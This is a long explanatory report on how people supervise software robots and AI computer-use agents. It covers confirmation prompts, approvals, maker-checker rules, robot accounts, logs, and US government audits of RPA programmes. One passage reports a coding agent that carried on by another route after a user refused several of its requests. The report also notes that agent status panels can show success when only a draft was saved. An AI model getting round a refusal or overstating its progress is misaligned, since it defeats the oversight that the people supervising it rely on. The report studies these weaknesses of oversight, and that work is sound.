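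UFO² also adds a control panel to the user's own desktop. The panel connects to the agent's session over an encrypted channel. The user can assign a task, check progress, answer a question or cancel, and the agent's session sends back status updates, errors and a report when it finishes. Zhang and colleagues present the panel as a way to follow and partly control the work without opening the agent's window.

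The panel is convenient, but it is a weaker form of supervision than watching the screen because the user sees only messages about the work. The panel may show a success message when the agent has only saved a draft.

UFO² has a second safeguard for risky actions, such as deleting important files, closing a program with unsaved work or turning on a webcam. When an action matches set criteria, the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm it. Users and administrators can change the criteria by editing a written prompt. This partly makes up for the user no longer watching continuously, because they only have to look when the agent asks. However, the agent has to recognise that the action is risky. If it mistakes a delete button for a save button, it may not pause.

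Zhang and colleagues also argue that the separate session contains failures and protects the user's environment. They are right about stray clicks and frozen windows, but an agent with the user's credentials can still make a real payment to the wrong supplier from inside that session.

The experiments provide no direct evidence on supervision, including whether people work undisturbed beside the agent or notice its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ran UFO² on isolated virtual machines and checked the results automatically. None of the six main findings they list concerns the picture-in-picture window. UFO² completed up to 30.5 percent of the 154 tasks in one set, but that rate is out of date because current models are much stronger.

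It is also unclear when the window became available to users. The project's documentation, Microsoft's *UFO²*, presents it as a feature, but a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, marks it "coming soon". In the documentation's example, a user continues with email while the agent automates Excel reports. If the email program is Outlook, the limit on using Office in two sessions at once could interfere here too.

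### A separate account in Windows

Microsoft has since tested a similar arrangement in Windows itself. *Experimental Agentic Features* (Microsoft, 2025) describes the agent workspace, a separate Windows session in which an AI agent can click, type and scroll while the user keeps working. Copilot Actions, a preview feature of Microsoft's assistant, uses this workspace. Users can watch Copilot work or minimise it and do something else, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11*.

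Unlike UFO², the workspace gives each agent its own Windows account, which makes it easier to tell the agent's actions from the user's. As a side effect in the preview, Windows could warn that "Someone else is still using this PC" if the user tried to shut down the computer during a Copilot task. The warning refers to the agent rather than a person, but it is useful to a user who has forgotten that the agent is still working.

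Even with a separate account, the agent can, with permission, read and change the user's files in six common folders, including Documents and Downloads. If the user signs the agent in to the company's online accounting system as the clerk, the system will probably still record the agent's actions under the clerk's name.

Microsoft's stated principles also call for a tamper-evident log and ways to review an agent's plan and monitor its execution. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) adds that users should be able to take over the agent's actions. As of December 2025, the workspace was still an experimental preview that was off by default, so these principles describe Microsoft's goals as well as what it had built.

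### Pausing and taking over a browser agent

OpenAI runs the browser remotely, so the user and the agent don't compete for the mouse. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that asks the user for permission before opening a new website. Users can choose to approve each site individually, have ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow all sites. To log in, the user fills in a secure form that sends the username and password to the remote browser without showing them to the model. The model can then use the signed-in account, including for later tasks, until the login expires.

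The cloud browser relies more on pausing for the user than on the user watching continuously. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT should ask for confirmation before it makes a financial or legal commitment or does something hard to undo. The user should then check details such as the recipient, date and price. If a website requires a step the browser does not support, it should stop and return the page to the user.

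Users of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can also take control of the remote browser. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promised that they could interrupt, take over or stop a task at any point. When a task needs a login, the agent pauses and asks the user to take over. OpenAI captures no screenshots while the user has control. *ChatGPT agent* recommends taking over to enter any sensitive information, and stopping the task immediately if something looks suspicious. That advice only helps users who are watching the browser or check it in time.

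In OpenAI's Atlas browser, the agent would pause on certain sensitive sites to ensure that the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. This addressed the main weakness of a separate window, that the user may not be looking at it, more directly than a stop button does, although a person can still miss an error on a page open in front of them. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026. It moved browser work to ChatGPT, including a desktop app in which the agent can use several tabs, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

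Pausing screenshots while the user has control protects the user's password but leaves a gap in the visual record. Suppose a clerk takes over to log in to the accounting system, notices a wrong invoice total and corrects it before handing back control. The agent didn't see the correction, so it may treat the new total as an error and restore the old one. The clerk should tell the agent about the correction and check the total again before the agent saves the invoice.

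## Exceptions and approvals: when the robot stops for a person

A takeover depends on the clerk noticing that something is wrong, so RPA developers usually also write stops into the script.

### Business exceptions and system exceptions

A business exception occurs when data is missing, incomplete or against the company's rules, such as an invoice without an order number. A system exception, which UiPath calls an "application exception", is a technical fault, such as a page that does not load. Retrying may work after a technical fault, which can clear up by itself, but it will not supply a missing order number.

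Unattended robots often take invoices from a queue, a list of work items that the orchestrator holds. When a robot cannot finish an item, the script marks the item as failed and records the type of exception. UiPath retries an item after a system exception if the customer has turned on automatic retries for that queue, but by default it does not retry business exceptions. UiPath gives the example of a phone number with a missing digit. A financial program will reject the number however often the robot enters it, so UiPath suggests notifying a person instead.

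The developer decides which type the script reports, and choosing the wrong one wastes time. If the script reports a missing order number as a technical fault, the robot keeps retrying an invoice it cannot process. If it reports a frozen page as a business exception, a clerk receives an invoice with nothing wrong with it.

Retries can also do damage. If the accounting program saves an invoice but freezes before showing a confirmation, the robot reports a system exception and the next attempt enters the same invoice again. A careful developer has the script search for the invoice number before every attempt.

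Some errors, such as the total typed into the Discount field, cause no exception. Somebody has to look for them, and that is the main purpose of an approval.

### The dialog box at the clerk's desk

An attended robot can prompt the employee for input. According to Microsoft's *Message boxes actions*, a Power Automate script can show a message with buttons, or request text, a date, a file or a choice from a list. If an order number is missing, for example, the robot opens a box, the clerk types the number, and the robot continues. Microsoft announced that from 31 July 2026 these scripts could also open forms built in Power Apps, its tool for making small business applications.

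The developer also has to decide what happens if the clerk is away. Normally the message box waits until somebody presses a button. The developer can instead set it to close automatically, and the script then continues as if the clerk had pressed the default button. With automatic closing on, the default is the first button and the wait is three seconds, unless the developer changes them. A box with the question "Save this invoice?" and the buttons Yes and No would therefore save the invoice if nobody responded within three seconds.

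Dialog boxes also limit a script to attended mode. If the script runs without an interactive session, Power Automate cannot show the box and raises an error.

### The task in someone's inbox

An unattended robot has nobody to ask, so it leaves a question and stops. UiPath's *Action Center user guide* uses invoice processing to explain how this works:

1. The robot runs the job until it reaches a step that needs a person, and the job is then suspended.
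2. A task appears in Action Center, UiPath's inbox for such questions, with the status "Unassigned".
3. An administrator assigns the task to a suitable employee, who receives a notification.
4. The employee checks the invoice and completes the task.
5. The job resumes on any robot that is available.

A suspended job does not occupy a robot, so a company can have many invoices waiting for answers without buying more machines. In UiPath's example, robot Z starts a job and robot X finishes it because Z is busy when the answer arrives. In the forum thread *How to resume attended Process after action center suspension?*, a participant explained that a suspended job keeps only its current variables. The second robot would therefore have to open the accounting program and find the invoice again. It should also check that the invoice is still unpaid, since a colleague may have paid it by hand in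 the meantime.

The same thread shows why the inbox suits unattended robots better. Terry_Marr tried to use it in an attended process and could not get the job to resume. One reply pointed out that a job that resumed automatically could take over the screen while the employee was doing other work.

In Power Automate, the process sends an approval request and waits. According to Microsoft's *Get started with approvals*, a company can require everyone to approve, so that one rejection is enough to reject the request, or accept the first answer from anyone on the list. It can also ask approvers one after another, or replace "approve" and "reject" with its own options. Approvers can answer from an Outlook email or a Teams message. This is convenient, but a manager who answers a request about an invoice by email may see only the details the developer included, not the current invoice in the accounting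 program.

The products differ most when nobody answers.

| Checkpoint | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Power Automate message box | It waits, or presses the default button if the developer has set a time limit |
| Power Automate approval | The process fails after 28 days, but the request stays in the inbox |
| UiPath task | It waits, unless the developer adds a timer that alerts the employee, reassigns or unassigns the task, or completes it automatically |

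Microsoft calls the leftover requests "abandoned approvals", and somebody has to delete them by hand. Until then, a manager could approve an invoice on day 30 and think the payment was on its way when no process was waiting for the answer. UiPath's automatic completion needs even more care because it could approve a payment when nobody answered in time, so the developer should make sure the script treats an expired task as a refusal.

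Recent changes to Action Center mainly help employees get through their tasks. UiPath's *August 2026* release notes describe a filter for tasks that are overdue or due soon (meaning 80 percent of the allotted time has passed). Another filter lets employees hide fields with no flagged issues when they check the figures that software has read from a document. But the button that confirms all values also confirms the hidden ones, so a clerk can approve an invoice total without having seen it.

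### Maker-checker when the maker is a robot

Banks and accounts departments have long used the maker-checker rule, under which one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. The rule is meant to catch honest mistakes and to prevent anyone from stealing alone. A robot has no motive to steal, but the people who program it, start it or supply its data might. A company that applies the rule to a robot's work therefore has to work out who the maker is.

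With an attended robot, the maker is the clerk whose account it uses, so a clerk who starts the robot and then approves the invoice has approved their own work. With an unattended robot, the robot can prepare the invoice under its own account and an employee can approve it. The developer should not be that employee, because they would be checking the results of a rule they wrote themselves. (Separate accounts for maker and checker allow the accounting program to enforce all this.)

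The software does not necessarily stop the person who started a job from approving it. According to UiPath's *Action Center release notes* (2026), administrators can control separately who may take an unassigned task and who may assign tasks to others. The update gave the right to take tasks to ordinary users who could already view and edit them. These permissions depend on a person's role and folder, not on who started the job. If the clerk who started the job has access to the same folder, the company has to remove the clerk's right to take tasks or route the task to someone else. In Power Automate, a request that accepts the first answer creates the same problem if the maker is on the list of approvers.

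A second script can also act as checker, comparing every invoice with the purchase order and delivery record without the lapses of attention that repetitive work causes in people. But it tests only the conditions somebody has written down, and if the same developer wrote both scripts, both may contain the same misunderstanding. It works best as a filter that clears ordinary invoices and sends mismatches, new bank details and large sums to a person.

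### What an approval catches: an illustrative calculation

Approvals can take hours of staff time. In an invented example, a company's robot receives 1,000 invoices a day, 8 percent of them are exceptions, and a clerk needs 3 minutes for each exception. The 80 exceptions take 4 hours of clerk time a day.

The robot enters the other 920 invoices without stopping. Suppose it gets 0.5 percent of them wrong without raising an exception, which is 4.6 errors a day. If a clerk approves all 920 at one minute each, the work takes 15 hours and 20 minutes a day, enough to occupy about two full-time employees. The company could instead check a random 5 percent, or 46 invoices, in 46 minutes, but that sample would contain only 0.23 errors on average.

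These figures count the errors in the invoices that reviewers check, and reviewers miss some of them. The number caught per day is *E* × *c* × *d*, where *E* is the number of errors per day (4.6), *c* is the share of invoices reviewed, and *d* is the share of errors in those invoices that the reviewer notices.

| Share noticed (*d*) | All 920 reviewed: caught / missed per day | 5% sample: one error caught about every | Review time per error caught |
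|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.1 / 0.5 | 5 days | 3 h 42 min |
| 50% | 2.3 / 2.3 | 9 days | 6 h 40 min |
| 20% | 0.9 / 3.7 | 22 days | 16 h 40 min |

The last column is the same for both kinds of review. A random sample costs less only because it finds fewer errors. The cost per error depends entirely on how attentive the reviewer is, and it is hard to stay attentive when 199 out of 200 invoices are correct.

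Sampling works much better when a single fault causes many errors. If an update to the accounting program makes the robot enter a tenth of the invoices wrongly, the sample of 46 will contain 4.6 errors on average, and a reviewer who notices only half of them will catch at least one on about 91 percent of days. With the original, scattered errors, the same reviewer catches one on about 11 percent of days. A small sample is therefore a decent way to detect faults in a script, because they tend to repeat. It may work less well for a browser agent, if the agent's mistakes vary from run to run.

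The company could also add a second approver. If each notices half of the errors, independently of the other, together they catch 75 percent and spend nearly 31 hours a day doing it. If both miss the same errors, the second approver catches no additional errors.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Three people at its loan operation missed the same error, and the bank sent roughly $900 million instead, including the whole principal of the loan.

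Staff made the payment by hand. According to Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the lawsuit that followed, they entered the interest payment in the bank's software as a full repayment of the loan and meant to divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required entries in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, but the maker, who worked for a contractor, filled in only PRINCIPAL. A colleague checked the entry and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. Both believed, like the maker, that the one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show the amount, and the staff expected some money to leave because they were paying interest.

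Getting the money back took two years in court. According to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022), some creditors returned the money, but ten asset managers did not. They argued that the bank had paid exactly what the lenders were owed, and that they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would make such a mistake. Furman ruled for them in February 2021. An appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022 because the debt was not due for another three years when the bank paid it.

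In the calculation, *d* was zero for this error, however carefully the two checkers read the screen, though they might well have caught a mistyped account number. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. A screen showing the total about to leave the bank would have helped more, because the checkers could have compared it with the interest they meant to pay without knowing what each field did.

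When a robot stops for approval of an invoice, the approver needs to know the form well to judge a request that lists field values. Even a manager who has never seen the accounting program can judge a request that reads "This will pay $94,000 to a bank account we have not used before".

Citibank's transaction was probably rare and strange, and approvals probably stop ordinary mistakes every day without anyone writing about them. A single disaster cannot show how often the rule works, but this one does show that the number of approvers is a poor measure of protection when they all learned the same procedure.

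### Caseworkers and robots in Swedish welfare offices

Everyone could agree afterwards on what Citibank should have paid, but welfare decisions are harder to check because two competent caseworkers can reach different answers. In some Swedish municipalities, a robot does part of the investigation when someone applies for social assistance, the country's last-resort benefit. It then submits a proposed decision, which social workers may review, according to Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*.

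Municipalities have given the caseworker different roles. In Nacka, near Stockholm, a caseworker considered every proposal. Trelleborg, in the south, let the robot decide some applications by itself, and from June 2019 these included refusals. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decisions, reported a survey in which 8 percent of municipalities used some form of automation and only Trelleborg used it to make decisions. Critics objected that a professional social worker must assess each application for financial aid individually.

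*Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) compared 800 cases from four medium-sized municipalities, half from before the robots were introduced and half from after. It found that RPA could relieve social workers of some administration, but that individual assessments still needed a person. It also found that decisions were far less generous after the change, although RPA use was not significantly related to whether applicants were found eligible.

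Both results can be true, although they seem to conflict. The drop in generosity was most noticeable for applications outside the National Benefit Standard, the fixed amounts that cover ordinary living costs. These applications were much more likely to be refused. They also depend most on a caseworker's judgement, so caseworkers may have become stricter, or the applications may have changed, for reasons unrelated to the robot. Comparing cases from before and after cannot show which explanation is correct.

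It also cannot show what the caseworkers' sign-off added. To measure this, a researcher needs the robot's proposal and the final decision in the same case, along with the reason for any change. The Stockholm project aimed to study on what grounds social workers reconsider proposals, which is the right question. Even with those records, a low number of changes could mean either that the proposals were good or that the caseworkers had stopped reading them.

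Sign-off may be worth having even if it changes few decisions, because an applicant who is refused help can ask a named official to explain why. But a municipality should not count this accountability as evidence that sign-off catches errors.

### Confirmation prompts from AI agents

An RPA developer chooses the exact steps at which the robot stops, but the supplier of a browser agent has to describe in general terms when the agent should ask. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, depend mainly on whether an action commits the user to something or is hard to undo.

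A rule based on consequences makes sense because the type of action reveals little about its risk. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a click is a minor action but becomes high-risk if it confirms something destructive. They also warn that what an agent acts on can differ from what it checked a short time earlier. If the clerk approves a payment and the page changes before the agent clicks, the approval may apply to a different payment. As with UFO², the rule works only if the model detects the risk, whereas a script with a stop before Save stops there whether or not the invoice looks risky.

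The best recent evidence on how people answer such prompts comes from programmers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The participants used coding agents such as Claude Code, which ask for permission to run commands or change files. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7 percent reported reading requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimming them, and 20.6 percent approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster.

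About three quarters of respondents checked requests more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read than to let it change something. This suggests that people would pay more attention to a few prompts for serious actions than to a steady stream. But these are self-reports from volunteers, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have grown careless than admit it. Programmers can also undo many of an agent's changes with their usual tools, while a clerk may not be able to recall a payment.

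Salerno and colleagues also report that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, though people often treat it as proof. In the invoice example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of the robot's work, and one who never looked would approve 100 percent. It is more useful to measure how many bad requests people approve. An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, comes closer to doing this. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on a model to review them, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. One likely reason is that participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make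 decisions as actions came up, which they had hoped to avoid.

The timing of a prompt also matters. Salerno and colleagues cite another study, by Zhou and others, in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished task, since an early error can spoil everything after it. The clerk might first confirm which invoice the agent has picked from the email, and then the supplier, bank account and amount before the agent saves. If the agent has picked last month's invoice, the clerk can catch the mistake at the first prompt, when it is still easy to fix.

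It also matters whether the model or ordinary code writes the prompt. If the model has misread 1,000 as 7,000 and then describes the payment, the clerk may approve a description that repeats the mistake or one that doesn't match the form. Ordinary code that copies the amount from the form would at least show what the agent is about to submit, so the clerk could compare it with the original invoice. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether an action can be undone, and how.

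Refusals are harder to handle with agents than with RPA. When a manager rejects an invoice, an RPA script follows the branch that its developer wrote for rejections. One of the interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users refuse either a single action or the whole approach. A clerk who refuses to let a browser agent change a supplier's bank details probably does not want it to change them through another page either.

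## Robot accounts, logs and who reads them

A company may discover only months later that it paid the wrong supplier. By then nobody remembers approving the payment, so staff have to work out from records which person or robot entered the invoice. Whether they can depends largely on which account the robot used and what it logged.

### Whose account the robot uses

An attended robot should act with the credentials and rights of the employee who runs it. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) includes this rule in its guidelines for RPA developers, according to *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), a report by the department's independent auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). Under this rule, the accounting program blocks the robot from doing anything the clerk isn't allowed to do, and it records the robot's entries under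 the clerk's name.

An unattended robot should have its own named account and a custodian responsible for it. If it used a clerk's account, the accounting program would record invoices the robot entered at three in the morning as the clerk's work. The robot would also gain new rights whenever the clerk was promoted, and it would stop working when the clerk changed the password or left the company.

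The federal policy closest to this second rule is looser. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages government buildings and purchasing, runs robots through accounts for "non-person entities". *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), by GSA's Office of Inspector General, reprints part of the agency's 2020 RPA policy. The policy required staff to state in each computer system's security plan whether robots signed in with their own credentials, their custodian's, or those of a named "Robot User", but it did not prescribe which to use. If a robot's rights differed from the custodian's, the plan had to explain how.

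Somebody also has to manage a robot's account. Many systems require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, which a robot doesn't have. In its policy, GSA asked for an explanation of how each system handled this and when the robot's credentials would change. If one of three custodians who know a robot's password moves to another job, that person can still sign in as the robot until somebody changes the password, and the records will show only the robot's name.

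### One database search

HUD OIG found an attended robot that signed in to a database with a machine ID, a credential that identifies a computer instead of a person. The auditors pointed out that the database could not readily link a search to the employee who made it.

In an invented example, two employees, Ana and Ben, use this robot on the same morning, and Ben uses it to look up a tenant's file at 10:42. Because the robot logs in with a machine ID, the database records only that the robot's machine opened the file, whereas it would have recorded Ben's name if the robot had used his credentials. If the file later leaks, investigators can see when the search took place but not whether Ana or Ben made it. They would need the robot's own log to find out who started the run, and HUD was not storing its robots' logs centrally.

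The machine ID can also let employees see files they have no right to read. The database checks the rights of the account that signs in, so if the machine ID can open files from every region, the robot will show them to an employee who is allowed to see only one region. HUD OIG warned of this possibility but did not report that anyone had exploited it. HUD replied that the robot was older than the guidelines and that developers should avoid the practice. It had not yet changed the robot when the evaluation ended.

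### What a log contains

An RPA log usually contains the name and number of the job, the account and machine it ran on, and a line for each recorded step with the time and result. If a step fails, the robot adds an error message. Developers can add their own messages, and some products can save screenshots. Administrators often choose how much detail to keep, so one company's log may contain every click while another's contains only the start, the end and any errors.

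In this invented example, the clerk's company has started letting the robot pay invoices as well as enter them. The detailed log below is from job 4471, "Enter and pay invoice", which ran under the account j.meyer on the machine ACCOUNTS-07.

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Start job | OK |
| 09:14:05 | Click "New invoice" | OK |
| 09:14:07 | Type "Harbour Print" into "Supplier search" | OK, text verified |
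| 09:14:09 | Click first row of search results | OK |
| 09:14:11 | Type "HP-2291" into "Invoice number" | OK, text verified |
| 09:14:12 | Type "1,840.00" into "Amount" | OK, text verified |
| 09:14:14 | Click "Save and pay" | OK |
| 09:14:17 | Look for message "Payment sent" | Found |
| 09:14:18 | End job | Successful |

The robot paid Harbour Print in Hull for an invoice from Harbour Print in Leeds. It had picked the first search result, which had always been right for two years because the company had only one supplier of that name. The day before this run, a colleague added the Hull firm, which comes first alphabetically. Every line in the log is correct, but none shows which supplier was in the first row.

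The developer could have had the robot read the supplier's number from the screen after the click and log it next to the number on the invoice. Someone reading the log could then see the mismatch, although it would be better for the script to compare the two numbers and stop if they differ. A developer who did not think of a second Harbour Print while writing the script would probably not have thought of this log line either, so it helps if someone who knows the work, such as the clerk, reviews the list of things to log.

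A screenshot taken just before "Save and pay" would also show the supplier's address, even if nobody had foreseen the problem. But screenshots take up far more storage than text and would show suppliers' bank details to everyone who can read the log. Companies that record support sessions have the same difficulty.

The accounting program's own record of the payment does name the Hull firm. An investigator can combine the two records if they share a specific detail, such as the invoice number. Without one, this can be hard, as auditors found at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

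The IRS had a robot that collected information from several websites to help staff decide whether a vendor was fit to receive a contract. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), a report by the agency's inspector general, TIGTA, compared a year of the robot's usage records with records of 2,774 new contracts. Both sets of records contained the vendor's identification number. The auditors matched the robot's use to 1,096 contracts and found no use for 792. Another 60 had restricted vendor numbers. For the remaining 826, the auditors could not establish a distinct link between a contract and a use of the robot.

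A likely reason is that one vendor can hold several contracts, so the records would show that somebody had checked the vendor but not for which contract. Adding the contract number to each usage record would probably have solved the problem. TIGTA also did not test whether the robot's information was accurate, so even a clear match shows only that someone used the robot.

### What GSA's auditors found

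The US General Services Administration (GSA) began its RPA programme in 2018. By December 2022 it had 119 active robots and had retired another 24. GSA policy required three kinds of monitoring, but its Office of Inspector General found that the agency had carried out none of them.

| Requirement | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring | To alert managers if a robot read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorised to | GSA never built it |
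| Weekly log reviews by custodians | To find errors in a robot's logic or processing | Custodians never received access to the logs |
| Annual review of each robot | To check its security and approve it for another year | The programme did not complete the reviews |

Managers told the auditors that many of the policy's requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in it. In February 2023, about four months into the audit, GSA published a new version of the policy that left out all three.

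The managers may have been right about the workload. If a weekly review took 20 minutes, an invented figure, 119 robots would need about 40 hours of reviewing a week, or one full-time job divided among the custodians. A reviewer could also read a log like the one for Harbour Print and find nothing wrong. These are reasons to design a better check, such as having custodians review a sample of runs or using software to flag a robot that suddenly changes ten times as many records as usual. The second check resembles the baseline monitoring that GSA also deleted. The auditors objected that GSA had removed the requirements without fully assessing what the programme needed.

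The auditors found similar problems in the security plans for the systems that robots used. A system's security plan describes how the agency protects it and which other programs connect to it. The auditors chose 20 active robots and read the plans for the systems those robots used, which were 16 of the 21 GSA systems that robots had access to. GSA had not updated any of the 16 plans as its policy required. Seven did not mention robots at all, and ten did not list and authorise the robots' accounts. The auditors had picked the robots by judgement, so the results cannot be generalised to the other five systems.

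Security staff therefore could not rely on the plans to show which robots had access to a system. When GSA learned of the gaps, it changed the plan updates from a requirement to "suggested actions". The programme's security manager said that each system's staff should decide whether an update was necessary. The auditors replied that the programme's managers were in the best position to know which robots used which systems.

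The audit also examined whether GSA removed people's access after retiring a robot. The 24 retired robots had 56 custodians, and GSA failed to remove access for 55 of them within 14 days, the period the auditors took from its access policy. Eight still had access when the auditors checked. Two custodians of a robot that handled social security numbers kept their access for more than four months, and seven custodians of a robot with similar data kept theirs for almost ten months. GSA had also not removed access for any of the 13 developers who had worked on the retired robots.

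The programme's director said nobody had considered how to retire robots when the programme started. Staff had used informal channels to ask for access to be removed, and the remaining documents were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. In June 2023 GSA introduced a process with a 30-day limit, but it applied only to custodians and conflicted with the 14-day limit in the access policy.

### GSA's objections

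GSA agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations but disputed parts of their finding.

GSA first objected to the warning that a robot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. It said its controls made such a mistaken deletion "technically impossible", and that no robot could delete or overwrite data unless programmed to. The auditors answered that the warning was background, not a finding, and that they had based it on a guide from the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a group GSA itself had set up. GSA's defence also leaves out the most likely cause of such an accident, which is a faulty rule that makes a robot overwrite the wrong records. The invoice robot paid the wrong supplier in the same way, while following its script exactly.

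GSA also said its policy changes ensured that robots operated securely, both initially and over time. The auditors replied that GSA had removed requirements as the audit team pointed out that the agency was not meeting them. GSA explained why it had dropped the requirement on security plans but agreed to restore it.

GSA's last objection, about the custodians, has some merit. It argued that its access policy only required staff to notify the account managers within 14 days, and set no deadline for removing access. The audit's description of the policy supports this reading, so "55 of 56" may be a slightly harsh count. But four and ten months are long delays either way. GSA added that it disabled retired robots promptly, which reduced the risk. This would stop a custodian from running the old robot, but custodians and developers could also have access to the systems and data the robot had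 used. The auditors repeated that many of them had kept that access, and GSA acknowledged that it needed to improve.

Four of the seven recommendations were still open on 31 March 2026, according to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026). GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists the same four. Under these recommendations, GSA would assess whether its monitoring works, enforce its RPA policy, and review the security plans of all systems that robots use to check that they address robots' access and the controls on it. GSA had moved the deadline from 31 July 2025 to 31 August 2026. The recommendation to create a proper process for removing access is no longer on the list.

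### HUD's missing logs

HUD's robots ran on virtual machines (simulated computers on a server), and an orchestrator could collect their logs centrally. But the system was not storing the logs, and neither the officials in charge nor the contractor who administered it knew this.

HUD OIG listed what the department could have learned from the logs, including how often each robot ran and how often it failed. Without them, the department did not notice that staff had stopped using two robots, or that a third was doing real work in an area meant only for development and testing. HUD's policy called for managers to monitor the logs, but only two federal employees were assigned to manage RPA, and both had other duties.

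HUD also greatly overstated what its robots had achieved. In March 2022 it counted 14 robots in production, but the auditors asked the offices meant to be using them and found only seven. Offices had abandoned two of the others without ever using them, and three were finished but not yet in use. HUD had counted the remaining two separately, although each ran as part of a single process with another robot.

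HUD estimated that the 14 robots saved 13,644 hours of work a year. The auditors' figure was about 1,015 hours, or 7 percent of that. Most of the difference came from early estimates that nobody had checked against actual use:

- HUD expected one robot to save 9,100 hours by summarising reports for an audit. It took about three years to build, and by then staff had processed the transactions by hand.
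- A robot that was meant to save 2,100 hours lost part of its function during development, and the office now expected 24.
- Three billing robots each appeared in the total with 500 hours, but the estimate of 500 was for all three together.

Anyone with a central log could have caught some of this quickly, because a robot with no runs cannot be saving any time. To calculate the hours saved, HUD also needed to know how long the task took by hand and how much time employees spent starting the robot and correcting its work.

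A log would also have missed the problem with the robot that worked but kept its user from doing anything else while it ran. An official judged it impractical and said the office would not have chosen the task for RPA if it had known about this limit. A log might show successful test runs and then no further runs, and somebody would have to ask the user why.

At HUD, too, an employee who had been given access to test a robot still had it more than two years later, although HUD had abandoned the project. HUD's list of people with access also didn't show that five users could make changes.

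HUD did not dispute the finding. HUD OIG's undated page on the federal oversight website lists all four recommendations as open, including those on keeping central logs and on using the attending employee's credentials.

### Savings that nobody had verified

HUD OIG contrasted HUD with GSA, whose robots had reportedly saved an estimated 430,000 hours, but noted that it had not checked other agencies' figures. Nine months later, GSA's inspector general found that GSA could not support its claims.

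GSA told the public in its 2020 financial report that more than 70 robots freed up over 240,000 hours a year. In the November 2023 audit, GSA OIG called this figure "inaccurate and unreliable" because the programme had not verified the hours with the people who used the robots. GSA also did not track what each robot cost, so it could not tell whether any of them saved money.

This audit turned out better than the one on security. In June 2026, GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded that the agency had taken appropriate action on both recommendations and that nothing further was necessary. The reviewers examined GSA's documents and did limited testing, but did not publish a new estimate of the hours saved.

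Overestimating a robot's savings can weaken supervision as well as budgets. If managers believe a robot saves 2,100 hours a year, a few hours of log review each month seem minor. If it saves only 24 hours a year, the same review could take longer than doing the task by hand, and retiring the robot would make more sense.

### Weak controls and actual harm

These audits are good evidence that an agency can have sensible rules for supervising robots and not follow them. The auditors compared written policies with access records, plans and interviews, and the agencies conceded most of the facts. But the audits cover only a few agencies, and GSA's auditors chose to audit its programme because they considered robots risky. Companies with stricter controls, such as banks, may do better.

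The audits report dozens of missing controls but little harm. GSA OIG reported no case of a robot leaking or destroying data. HUD OIG mentions one robot with reportedly inaccurate results, whose user was considering doing the task by hand again. A GSA manager could fairly argue that the robots had run for years without a known disaster.

However, an agency that doesn't read its logs will miss most errors like the Harbour Print one, so the lack of known harm is only weak reassurance. Auditors can look for such errors directly, as the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general did by checking a sample of automated benefit claims. Checking a sample of the work done by GSA's robots would reveal more about harm than another review of GSA's policies.

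Nobody did the weekly log reviews, so it is also unclear whether they would have caught anything. Custodians might have noticed failed runs, but one who has not done the task by hand for years may not recognise a wrong entry.

### Browser agents in a person's accounts

A browser agent that enters invoices through the clerk's signed-in account appears to satisfy the rule for attended robots. But the clerk's rights restrict an agent less tightly than a scripted robot, because the agent is not confined to a script's steps. If the clerk may change suppliers' bank details, the accounting program will let the agent change them too.

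An agent may also keep working after the clerk has left the desk, which in effect makes it an unattended robot using the clerk's account. No one could then tell from the accounting program's records alone whether the clerk or the agent had changed the bank details.

For work like this, the rule for unattended robots is probably the better model. The company could give the agent its own account in the accounting program, with permission to enter invoices but not to pay them or edit suppliers. The agent's record should also name the person who gave it the task, so that separate accounts don't hide who was responsible. This is practical in business software that allows several users with different rights, but much harder on a shopping or travel website that gives each customer one account.

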